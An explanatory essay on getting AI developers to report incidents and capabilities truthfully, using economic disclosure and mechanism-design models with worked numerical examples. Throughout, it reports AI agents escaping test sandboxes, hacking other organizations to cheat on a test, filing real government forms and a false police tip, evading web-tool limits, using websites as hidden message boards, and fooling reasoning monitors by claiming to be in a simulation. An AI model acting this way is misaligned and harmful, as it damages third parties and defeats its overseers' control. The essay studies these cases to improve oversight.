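# Getting truthful reports of AI incidents and capabilities from rival developers

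## What developers are asked to report, and what makes a reporting scheme truthful

In AI incident and capability reporting, developers (the companies that build advanced AI systems) tell others what went wrong with their systems and what those systems can do. Reports may go to a regulator, a neutral body, rival developers or the public. Governments want these reports because developers know far more about their own systems than anyone outside. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a "major knowledge gap" between companies and governments, and argues that mandatory reports of serious events, which companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose, help to close it.

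On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained internet access and hacked into another company to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The company was Hugging Face, which runs an open-source AI platform. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes the incident as the first publicly known case of its kind. More cases followed, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report. A developer that reports honestly can lose customers, face lawsuits and lose its lead over rivals, so a scheme that merely asks for honesty may get few honest reports.

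### Incidents and capabilities

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead defines incidents by their effects, as events that caused harm or could have, which includes near misses. The US federal guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) bases its definition on control. It counts significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits, even if they affect nobody outside the operator's organization.

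Whether developers report by harm done or by limits crossed affects which real cases they count. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. This was an incident if judged by limits crossed but at most a near miss if judged by harm, so a developer using the harm test could leave it out of its count in good conscience.

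Most of the events worth learning from are probably near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows yet whether the proportions are similar in AI. But a near miss has no victim to complain, so outsiders will seldom hear of one unless the developer tells them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

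A capability report is a developer's statement of what its models can do, including models it has not released. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks, along with incidents and near misses. Developers would share this information with governments, other participating developers and independent experts. They would share commercially sensitive details of how they train their models only with governments.

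Honest reporting requires different things for incidents and capabilities. An incident leaves traces, such as server logs, a strange login, or sometimes another company's records, and investigators who see the same traces should mostly agree on what happened. A capability report is an estimate that depends on how hard the developer tested. Suppose one team spends an afternoon asking a model to break into a mock network, gives it no tools, and it fails. Another team spends three weeks on the same model, with better tools and more computing time, and it succeeds. Both teams can truthfully report their results. A success shows that the model has the ability, while a failure shows only that this much effort did not bring it out. A developer that wants a reassuring capability report can therefore test lightly and get one without writing anything false.

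Developers can also be tempted to overstate as well as understate. Incident reports nearly always hurt the company that files them. A strong capability result, however, may please investors and alarm regulators, so the same developer can have reason to exaggerate it to investors and understate it to regulators.

Current practice tends to separate incident reporting from capability reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, treats incident reporting as formal notification, and a briefing to government on a novel capability as voluntary information sharing. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would combine them. Before deploying a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about the system's safety, and any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. The developer would have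 to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. A developer that had claimed a model lacked a capability would therefore have to report finding that the model had it. The proposal's weakness is that a developer could make only vague claims, which few events would clearly weaken.

### Looking, recording and reporting

A developer decides whether to look for problems, whether to record what it finds, and whether to report it, and a reporting scheme can fail at any of these steps. The stages in the federal guidance roughly match these steps, running from monitoring for unexpected activity, through collecting and retaining evidence, to notifying affected parties, the government and the public.

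Searching for incidents is the easiest part of reporting to overlook. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The speed suggests that the traces were already there and that no one had searched for them. A firm that hasn't searched can leave an incident unreported without lying, because it doesn't know the incident happened.

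Failures to record incidents are harder to notice. An engineer may see an odd network request, fix the flaw that allowed it and never open a ticket. A storage system may overwrite its logs after a few weeks, or the logs may not show which of a thousand agents (AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own) made the request. GovAI's brief recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable attribution of actions to agents. Without such records, a developer that later wants to be candid can report little beyond what its staff remember.

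Reporting raises the questions of when to report and whom to tell. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

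If the law punishes developers for hiding incidents they know about, but not for failing to detect incidents they could have found, the easiest way to comply is to monitor less. Reporting rules therefore need supporting rules on monitoring and record-keeping.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, Developer A finds that one of its agents left its test environment, and nobody outside the company has noticed. The flaw that let the agent out probably exists at rival developers too.

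- Reporting would cost A $20 million in lost business and legal exposure.
- Rivals would save $50 million between them by learning of the flaw.
- If A stays silent and someone finds out, A loses $60 million, before any fine.

A report makes society $30 million better off than if nobody ever disclosed the information, because rivals save $50 million and A loses $20 million. If anything, this figure is low, since some of A's lost business would go to its rivals and would not be a loss to society.

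But A does not collect the $50 million. Reporting would cost it $20 million for certain, while staying silent would cost it $60 million only if it were found out. If A puts the chance of discovery at one in ten, the expected cost of silence is $6 million, so managers acting in their shareholders' financial interest would keep quiet.

Since rivals gain more than A loses, they could in principle pay A for the warning. Any price between $20 million and $50 million would leave both sides ahead. But A can hardly describe the warning to buyers without revealing it, and each rival would like the others to pay. The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1954 that when many people share a good, it is in each person's interest to understate how much it is worth to them, in the hope of paying less.

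### Incentive compatibility and the participation constraint

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules produce good outcomes when the people subject to them hold private information. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz. He defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. A reporting scheme fits this definition. The message is A's report or silence, and the outcome is whatever follows, such as a fine, an inquiry or a warning to rivals.

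A scheme is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting truthfully. In Hurwicz's original version, truth must be the best choice whatever the others do. A weaker version, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that truth be best on average, given what each party expects of the others. The difference matters for incident reports because a developer looks careless if it is the only one to report an escape, but normal if nine others have already reported the same kind. Under the same rules, developers could therefore report honestly if they expect others to, or stay silent if they expect silence.

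A voluntary scheme must also meet the participation constraint, which requires that each party do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. Kolt and colleagues address this with reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. That gives A a reason to join, provided it expects other developers' warnings to help it more than its own disclosures hurt it. Reciprocity does not make A honest once it has joined, because A could file trivial reports, collect everyone else's warnings and keep the escape to itself. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, in which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) summarizes the same proposal, describes one remedy, where developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

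Meeting both conditions at once is hard, and often expensive. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed in the early 1970s how to get truthful answers about the value of a shared good. Suppose five rivals would each save $10 million from A's warning, and an organiser knows that the warning costs A $20 million. The organiser asks each rival what the warning is worth, buys it if the answers add up to more than $20 million, and charges each rival A's cost minus the sum of the other four answers. If everyone answers truthfully, the charge is $20 million − $40 million = −$20 million, so each rival receives $20 million on top of the $10 million it saves. Its total of $30 million equals society's net gain, so no rival can profit by lying. But the organiser has paid $100 million to the rivals and $20 million to A to produce that $30 million net gain. Each rival would also have to know what a warning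 was worth before hearing it.

Later designs balance the budget, but the Academy notes that the best-known one leaves some participants worse off than if they had stayed out, so it works only where participation is mandatory. Where joining is voluntary and every participant must agree, the chance of funding a shared project can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows that all could gain. The Academy gives the example of French villages, which required unanimity and took up drainage projects much later than English villages, which did not. A safety warning is like a drainage ditch in that one developer's use of it leaves just as much for the rest. This supports making reporting compulsory, though the argument is weaker for an industry with a handful of leading developers than for a model with very many participants.

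### The revelation principle and the recipient's promise

The revelation principle lets designers limit their search to schemes that ask each party directly for its private information, with rules that make truth the best answer. These schemes can produce any outcome that a more complicated scheme produces when each party acts in its own interest.

The proof starts with a scheme under which developers with serious escapes report them, developers with minor escapes stay silent, and both are doing what suits them best. A questionnaire that asks how serious the escape was can replace this scheme if the recipient promises to respond as the old scheme did, with an inquiry for a serious escape and nothing for a minor one. Developer A, with a minor escape, gains nothing by calling it serious, because it could have reported it under the old scheme and brought on the inquiry, but preferred not to.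 The same reasoning applies to a developer with a serious escape. So if no set of direct questions and promised consequences can produce a result, no other form or procedure can either. Roger Myerson's more general version of the principle also covers actions that the designer cannot observe, such as a developer's effort in looking for incidents.

The whole argument depends on the recipient's promise. Through the questionnaire, the recipient learns about minor escapes it never heard of before, but only by promising to do no more about them than it would have done without knowing. A regulator holding a list of unpunished escapes will feel pressure to act on it. If A foresees that, the truthful answer is no longer A's best one. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems that aim both to learn from events and to hold companies accountable are rare in practice, because the two goals often call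 for opposite designs.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Another developer could conclude from this either that it should report more fully or that it should report less.

How much a scheme must rely on promises depends on what the developer can fake. Verifiable evidence is information that a developer can withhold but not forge, such as a tamper-resistant log of an agent's network traffic.

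An unverifiable claim, such as "we tested hard and found nothing", is one that a developer could make whether or not it was true. A developer that keeps a log that it cannot alter can show the log or hide it, but cannot falsify its contents, and a recipient that knows the log exists can ask to see it. Incident reports benefit most from such logs. An outsider with access to a model can rerun a test that the model passed, but no document can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a report of low capability always rests partly on the developer's word about how hard it tested. Even for incidents, the log helps only if it is complete, and the developer decides whether to install it long before any agent escapes.

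## How much goes unreported, and why silence pays

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents developers report, because nobody has a list of all the incidents. Researchers can compare company disclosures with what journalists have found, or look at what turns up when developers or outsiders search old records again. Both methods show large gaps in reporting.

### What companies tell their investors

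Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, in their filings, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used these filings to check what companies had said about AI. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in those incidents. They sorted the incidents and the filings' warnings into the same 24 types of risk. Two AI models did most of the sorting, and a human coder who checked samples largely agreed with the main model.

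For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In half of these cases (950), the company had not warned of that type of risk before the incident and still did not in its next filing. In 845 cases, it warned of the risk both before and after. Companies added a first warning after only 99 incidents.

This test is easy for companies to pass, because a general warning is enough. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die. The incident counts as disclosed because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of harm. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but no warning matched that incident.

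Those two cases reflect a wider pattern. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which a system broke down, made errors or came under attack. They did so for only 2% of social system harms, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that cost explains the difference. A faulty product can bring its maker lawsuits and lost sales, while harm spread across the public rarely gives any one person grounds to sue.

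The study had data on disclosures but not on costs, so it could not test this explanation directly. Some large companies also fit it badly. Amazon had a relevant warning in place for 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, although their systems had injured workers or failed users. Perhaps no single incident at a company that size matters to investors. If so, a materiality standard lets a large company leave out an event that a small one would have to disclose.

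The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this may not mean that companies became more candid. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies warned of cyberattacks whether or not they faced much danger, and the warnings became a poorer guide to later breaches. AI warnings may be becoming less informative in the same way. In 746 of the 845 cases where a company already had a warning in place, it left the warning unchanged afterwards or reworded it without adding anything about the risk.

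Companies reported the incident itself in a securities filing in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. They probably tell somebody more often than that, because the figure excludes blog posts and private reports to regulators.

The study also misses incidents for other reasons. The databases depend on media coverage, so they omit incidents that never became public. The study also excludes companies not registered with the SEC, which at the time included the leading AI start-ups. OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

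Evidence on private developers is more limited. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 leading AI agents. Developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents for only four of them, but shared plenty of information about what their agents could do.

### What turns up in a second search

A database built from news can list only what someone has revealed. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its international incident monitor dated September 1, covers events from April to July in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. By that date, Anthropic had found another incident but had not yet made it public.

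Anthropic had disclosed the first three incidents on July 30. It found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model wrote and did, from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organization Anthropic had engaged to investigate, and found a fourth incident, from January.

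Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those more closely. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

So the first search, which Anthropic had every reason to do well, missed one of the four incidents. The second was far broader, but it too relied on an AI model to recognise trouble, which can fail. In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed this case, because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

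A further batch of cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's web tool

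Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier four. It also withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly because they asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes Anthropic's judgement hard for outsiders to check.

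More is known about one of these cases, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police in July. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the form read "I may have information regarding this case." Anthropic detected the tip only in late September, according to Hoefer, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened it by a week or two at most.

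Outsiders have also found activity that developers had not disclosed. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined a web security service's public records and found that AI agents had used the service to get around restrictions on their internet access, and had tried three times to hack public data providers. The activity went back to at least March 6, two months or more before the previously reported incidents at Hugging Face, a German wiki and the software repository RubyGems. Possible traces date from November 2025. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents.

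A week later the same group added records from a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports failed hacking attempts against sites run by the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives. The group found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

The Express Tribune (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that six independent investigations had found OpenAI agents using more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate. One researcher counted 18. This activity was closer to spam than to hacking, so OpenAI may not have thought of it as something to report.

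Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, catalogued 18 incidents and point out that each entered the public record only because someone noticed and disclosed it. The catalogue doesn't give a rate of incidents, because most of its sources do not say how many times agents ran without one. The exception is a set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute had deliberately turned internet access on and some safeguards off, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Even so, a report that gives the number of runs searched as well as the number of incidents found is much more informative than a list of incidents alone.

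### Concealment and failure to notice

Outsiders can't tell whether a developer is hiding an incident or hasn't noticed it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over the wiki to use as a message board. Anthropic was silent for longer about a false police tip, but for most of that time it didn't know about it.

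Sometimes only part of a company knows about a problem. Lemieux and Abouzeid write that an OpenAI team saw problematic behaviour in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but that raising the alarm did not bring an adequate response. A regulator might call this concealment because employees knew, while an engineer at the company might call it a missed warning.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In the running example, a report costs Developer A $20 million and discovery would cost it $60 million, so silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. A fine for hiding incidents or a higher chance of discovery could change A's decision.

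Neither would have much effect on a developer that has found nothing, and a duty to report gives it a reason not to look. If A looked and found a problem, it would face a certain cost of $20 million instead of an expected loss of at most $6 million. A may still look, because it wants to fix flaws before they do more damage.

Rules on monitoring and record-keeping, along with access for outside investigators, are better suited to incidents that developers fail to notice. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing files for METR, and Cable and colleagues worked from records that no AI developer controlled. But better logs won't make an unwilling developer disclose incidents unless someone else can read them.

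Recipients could at least tell weak monitoring from secrecy if every report gave the dates when the event happened, when the developer first noticed it, and when the developer told those affected. For the Philadelphia tip, those dates are July, late September and October 7, which suggest weak monitoring more than secrecy.

### What a report costs

Even a developer that knows about an incident has several reasons to keep quiet. Legal liability may be the most serious, because it is hard to cap. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a person suing for damages must show a harm, and an incident report is a written record of one. Plaintiffs can demand such records through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit hands over relevant documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 more lawsuits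 waiting on the outcome.

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says many companies instead keep "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which avoid the language of harm. McGregor advises them to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make products safer but also leave fewer candid records for people outside the company to learn from.

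The damage to a developer's reputation can be out of proportion to the harm. Anthropic said the October cases had little effect on anyone, but a false tip on a police website became national news. A rival whose agents had done the same thing would have avoided such headlines if it had never checked.

Reports also attract regulators' attention. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details are the most useful both for preventing a repeat and for helping a regulator or prosecutor build a case. A developer that wants to comply at the lowest risk will therefore report the event and leave out the explanation.

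Reporting an incident also helps competitors by saving them work. Anthropic built new safety tests partly from incidents that other companies had disclosed, including OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. It has published the full transcript of its Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it. How much helping competitors hurts the disclosing company depends on how closely it competes with those that benefit, and on whether the report reveals what its unreleased models can do.

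Staff time is probably the weakest reason for silence. Anthropic's searches were large, and its agreement with METR gave investigators access to its employees for at least eight weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes further work, including a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. But most of this work goes into investigating and fixing the problem, which a careful developer would do anyway. Writing the report and answering questions about it take much less time.

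Because these costs have different causes, removing one may not be enough to make reporting cheaper than silence. Suppose that $12 million of the $20 million that reporting would cost Developer A is legal exposure and $8 million is lost business. A promise that nobody can use the report in court would cut the cost of reporting to $8 million, which is still more than the $6 million expected cost of silence.

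### Why some developers disclose anyway

Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, and it plans to publish such findings regularly. This suggests that silence is not always in a company's interest.

Disclosing incidents can earn a developer goodwill. When Anthropic revealed that its models had tried to contact the police about apparent wrongdoing, a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly praised its openness and suggested that most other developers would have preferred to keep quiet. Disclosures can also support a company's policy aims. Anthropic cites its incidents as a reason for developers to coordinate on slowing AI development.

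A company that reports first also gives the first explanation. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models. In September it withdrew that explanation and said the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. The correction made Anthropic's models look worse, which is some evidence that the company was trying to be accurate. A less scrupulous company could have left the first explanation uncorrected.

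Disclosure is also more attractive when the news may come out anyway. Anthropic published its October cases nine days after Cable and colleagues described agents probing US government websites. There is no evidence that one prompted the other, but each new outside investigation raises the chance that something a developer has kept quiet will become public.

Investors may also reward openness, though perhaps not the most useful kind. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that type of risk. This gives companies a reason to publish broad warnings, but much less reason to report an incident that nobody else knows about.

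These benefits will vary between developers. A developer that markets itself on safety has more to gain from a reputation for candour than one that competes on price, so voluntary reports will come mostly from some companies. Comparing companies' totals could therefore be badly misleading. Anthropic reported four serious incidents after searching 481 million transcripts. A rival that reported none might have safer models, or might never have searched.

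## When silence is read as bad news

In the example so far, silence costs Developer A nothing unless someone finds out about the escape. But customers, investors and regulators could think less of any developer that says nothing about its safety record. Silence costs A $6 million on average and a report costs $20 million, so A would report if suspicion of silent developers cost it more than $14 million extra. In the early 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which suspicion is this strong. Under ideal conditions, it leads firms to disclose almost everything, so no law is needed.

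### How unravelling works

Suppose four developers each have a containment score, which measures how reliably their agents stay within their limits. The scores are 100, 40, 20 and 10. Each developer can prove its score or say nothing, but cannot fake a better one. Outsiders know the four scores but not which developer has which.

Four developers have scores of 100, 40, 20 and 10, and outsiders know the scores but not which developer has which. If all four stay silent, outsiders can only assume each has the average score, 42.5, so the developer with 100 does better by publishing. The remaining three average about 23, so the developer with 40 publishes next. That leaves an average of 15, so the developer with 20 publishes too. The last developer can stay silent, but everyone now knows its score is 10. Economists call this unravelling.

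*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that even a seller with no competitors faces this pressure. In its example, a seller has a box that can hold 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six on the label, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. Reputation plays no part, because the buyers have never dealt with the seller before and never will again.

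Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The regulator assumes that anything the firm leaves out is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything. In a second version, the regulator can absorb only a limited number of facts, and the firm picks the most favourable ones. A regulator with time to read only ten of a developer's hundred test reports should therefore expect to see the ten most favourable to the developer.

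Unravelling starts with the best developer, which must have evidence to disclose. A clean incident record is hard to prove, because the developer has to show that something did not happen. A developer whose agents have never escaped can prove it only with complete logs and a thorough search of them. Without those, outsiders cannot distinguish it from a developer that is hiding ten escapes. Capability reports have a similar problem, since a developer can prove that its model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one.

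### What unravelling assumes

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, list eight assumptions behind the result. With Grossman's condition that nobody can lie, that makes nine:

- Nobody can forge evidence. Otherwise every developer would claim a clean record, and the claims would be worthless. One study found that websites carrying a "trust" seal, whose issuer did little checking, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.
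- Quality runs along a single scale. If there are several, a developer can publish only the flattering ones.
- Developers know their own records, and outsiders know that they know. Otherwise a silent developer may simply have nothing to report.
- Disclosure costs nothing. Otherwise only developers with good enough records will pay for it.
- Competitors do not react to each other. Two rivals may both keep quiet if publishing would lead to a price war.
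- Customers will pay something for any improvement. If they choose only on price and ability, a good safety record earns a developer nothing.
- Customers all want the same things. If their tastes differ, more information can intensify price competition, so even good firms may prefer silence.
- Outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. If they assume that a silent developer is average, developers with below-average records will stay silent.
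- Outsiders know how much records vary across the industry. If they underestimate the danger, disclosure can damage every company at once.

Dranove and Jin illustrate the last point with cigarettes. A maker of less harmful cigarettes may not gain by saying so, because the announcement would also tell smokers how harmful cigarettes are. Before July 2026, few customers had probably thought much about agents escaping from tests, so a developer that advertised its excellent containment record would have told them that containment was a problem.

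Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a seller some of whose customers do not know that a product might be harmful. They found that the seller becomes less likely to disclose as the share of unaware customers grows. If the same holds for AI developers, the publicity since July should have made silence more suspicious, at least about escapes. It will have had less effect on how people read silence about kinds of failure that nobody outside the companies has heard of yet.

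### The excuse of not knowing

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers hold back information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings because outsiders cannot be sure the managers have any information to disclose.

A simple version of the model shows how much this excuse helps a silent developer. A developer's safety record, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). With probability p, the developer has evidence of x, which it can show or hide. Otherwise it has no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. Outsiders know p and rate a silent developer at the average record of all silent developers.

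A developer with evidence will show it if x is higher than the rating it would get for silence. Call that rating t. Two groups then stay silent:

- developers with no evidence, who make up a share 1 − p of the total and have an average record of 1/2
- developers hiding a record below t, who make up a share pt and have an average record of t/2

The rating for silence is the average across both groups:

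t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance of having evidence (p) | Threshold for disclosure (t) | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If even a few developers plausibly have no evidence, many others can hide bad records. When 90% of developers have evidence, roughly the quarter of them with the worst records still hide it, because outsiders might mistake them for the 10% that have none. Everyone discloses only when all developers have evidence (p = 1).

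This is the economic case for the legal duty to monitor systems and keep logs that GovAI's brief recommends. The duty makes a developer more likely to have evidence, and it lets outsiders know this. The second effect helps even if nobody outside the company reads the logs. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, models investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the information has to be before the firm will hide it. A regulator could therefore encourage disclosure just by confirming that a log exists and covers the right dates.

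Developers may not install good logs without such a duty. In the model, the average rating across all developers is 0.5 whatever the value of p, because outsiders are right on average. Better logs raise the ratings of developers with good records and lower those of developers with bad ones. A developer that does not yet know which kind it is can expect no gain in its rating but must pay for the logs. It may still keep logs for its own engineers, but these may not be the ones an investigator would want.

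The harsher inference also hurts some honest companies. At p = 0.99, a developer that truly has no evidence gets a rating of 0.09, although its record is average. Small companies with basic logging are the most likely to lack evidence, so regulators should probably give them time to install better systems before treating their silence as bad news.

Keeping logs is also not enough if nobody searches them. Anthropic had transcripts of its January incident for months before its staff came across them. In the model, a developer that hasn't read its logs still has no evidence, so a rule that requires developers to keep logs also needs to require them to search those logs.

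### When disclosure helps rivals

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia studied cases where everyone knows that a firm has evidence, but disclosing it would harm the firm. One such harm is that an incident or capability report helps competitors.

Suppose every developer has evidence to disclose, and disclosing it lowers a developer's payoff by c, measured on the same scale as the safety rating. If developers with ratings below T stay silent, their average rating is T/2. A developer at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing, which is worth T − c, and staying silent, which is worth T/2, so T = 2c. The worst fifth of developers stay silent when c is 0.1, and all of them do when c is 0.5.

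With both obstacles in place, better logs cannot bring the threshold in Dye's model below 0.20 when the disclosure cost is 0.1. Adding this cost raises the threshold from 0.41 to 0.52 for p = 0.5, from 0.24 to 0.35 for p = 0.9, and from 0.09 to 0.23 for p = 0.99. To lower it further, a scheme has to reduce the disclosure cost, for example by keeping the technical details from competitors, or penalize silence more heavily.

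More competition does not necessarily lead to more disclosure. *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2005) compares one seller with two sellers of somewhat different products and predicts more disclosure from the single seller when disclosure is costly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties who could each inform the same recipient. When disclosing is costly, one party's openness can weaken another's reason to speak up, and the recipient can even be worse off with more potential informants. If five developers know about the same flaw, each may leave it to the others to report it. When hiding information is costly instead, each developer's openness can encourage the rest. This is a reason to make concealment costly as well as removing the costs of disclosure.

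Dranove and Jin cite a theoretical result that when cost is the only reason for silence, a legal duty to disclose produces more disclosure than is good for society. This objection to forced disclosure seems weaker for incident reports like A's, which are worth more to rivals than they cost the developer.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

In practice, developers choose how much to test, although the discussion so far has assumed that they have or lack evidence by chance. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) shows that a duty to disclose test results can lead a seller not to test. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found.

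Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or flawed, and a $5 million test would show which it is. Customers will pay $100 million for a model they know is safe, nothing for one they know is flawed, and $50 million for one they believe nobody has tested.

If a developer has no duty to disclose, customers cannot tell whether its silence means it hasn't tested. If they assumed it hadn't and paid $50 million, it could test in secret, publish a good result to collect $100 million, and hide a bad one to collect the same $50 million. It would earn $75 million on average, or $70 million after paying for the test. Customers can work this out, so they treat silence as a hidden bad result and pay nothing. The developer therefore has to test and publish, which leaves it with an average of $45 million, and customers learn the truth.

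Now suppose the law makes developers publish every test result, and everyone obeys it. Customers then know that a silent developer hasn't run a test, so they pay it $50 million and no longer suspect it of hiding a bad result. That suspicion was what forced the developer to test. Testing would still leave it with only $45 million on average, so it stops testing, and customers learn nothing.

A duty to disclose does not always need a duty to test, because a developer will test anyway if it gains enough from finding a flaw early. In this example, the test is worthwhile if early discovery saves the developer more than $10 million whenever the model is flawed. Savings that large are plausible for faults that annoy paying customers, but less plausible for an agent that breaks into a stranger's website, since much of the damage falls on someone else. The case for compulsory testing is strongest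 for dangers that mainly harm outsiders.

Another option is to treat untested models as worse than average. If customers paid less than $45 million for an untested model, the developer would test it without being ordered to. A regulator could get a similar result by refusing to let untested models onto the market. But the regulator would have to keep refusing even when a developer correctly pointed out that its untested model was no more likely to be flawed than anyone else's.

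If everyone knows that a developer has run a test, the developer can no longer claim not to know the result, and its silence becomes suspicious again. So compulsory testing may lead developers to publish some results even without a duty to do so. They will not publish all of them if publishing is costly or if outsiders are too trusting, and in those cases regulators need to require both testing and publication.

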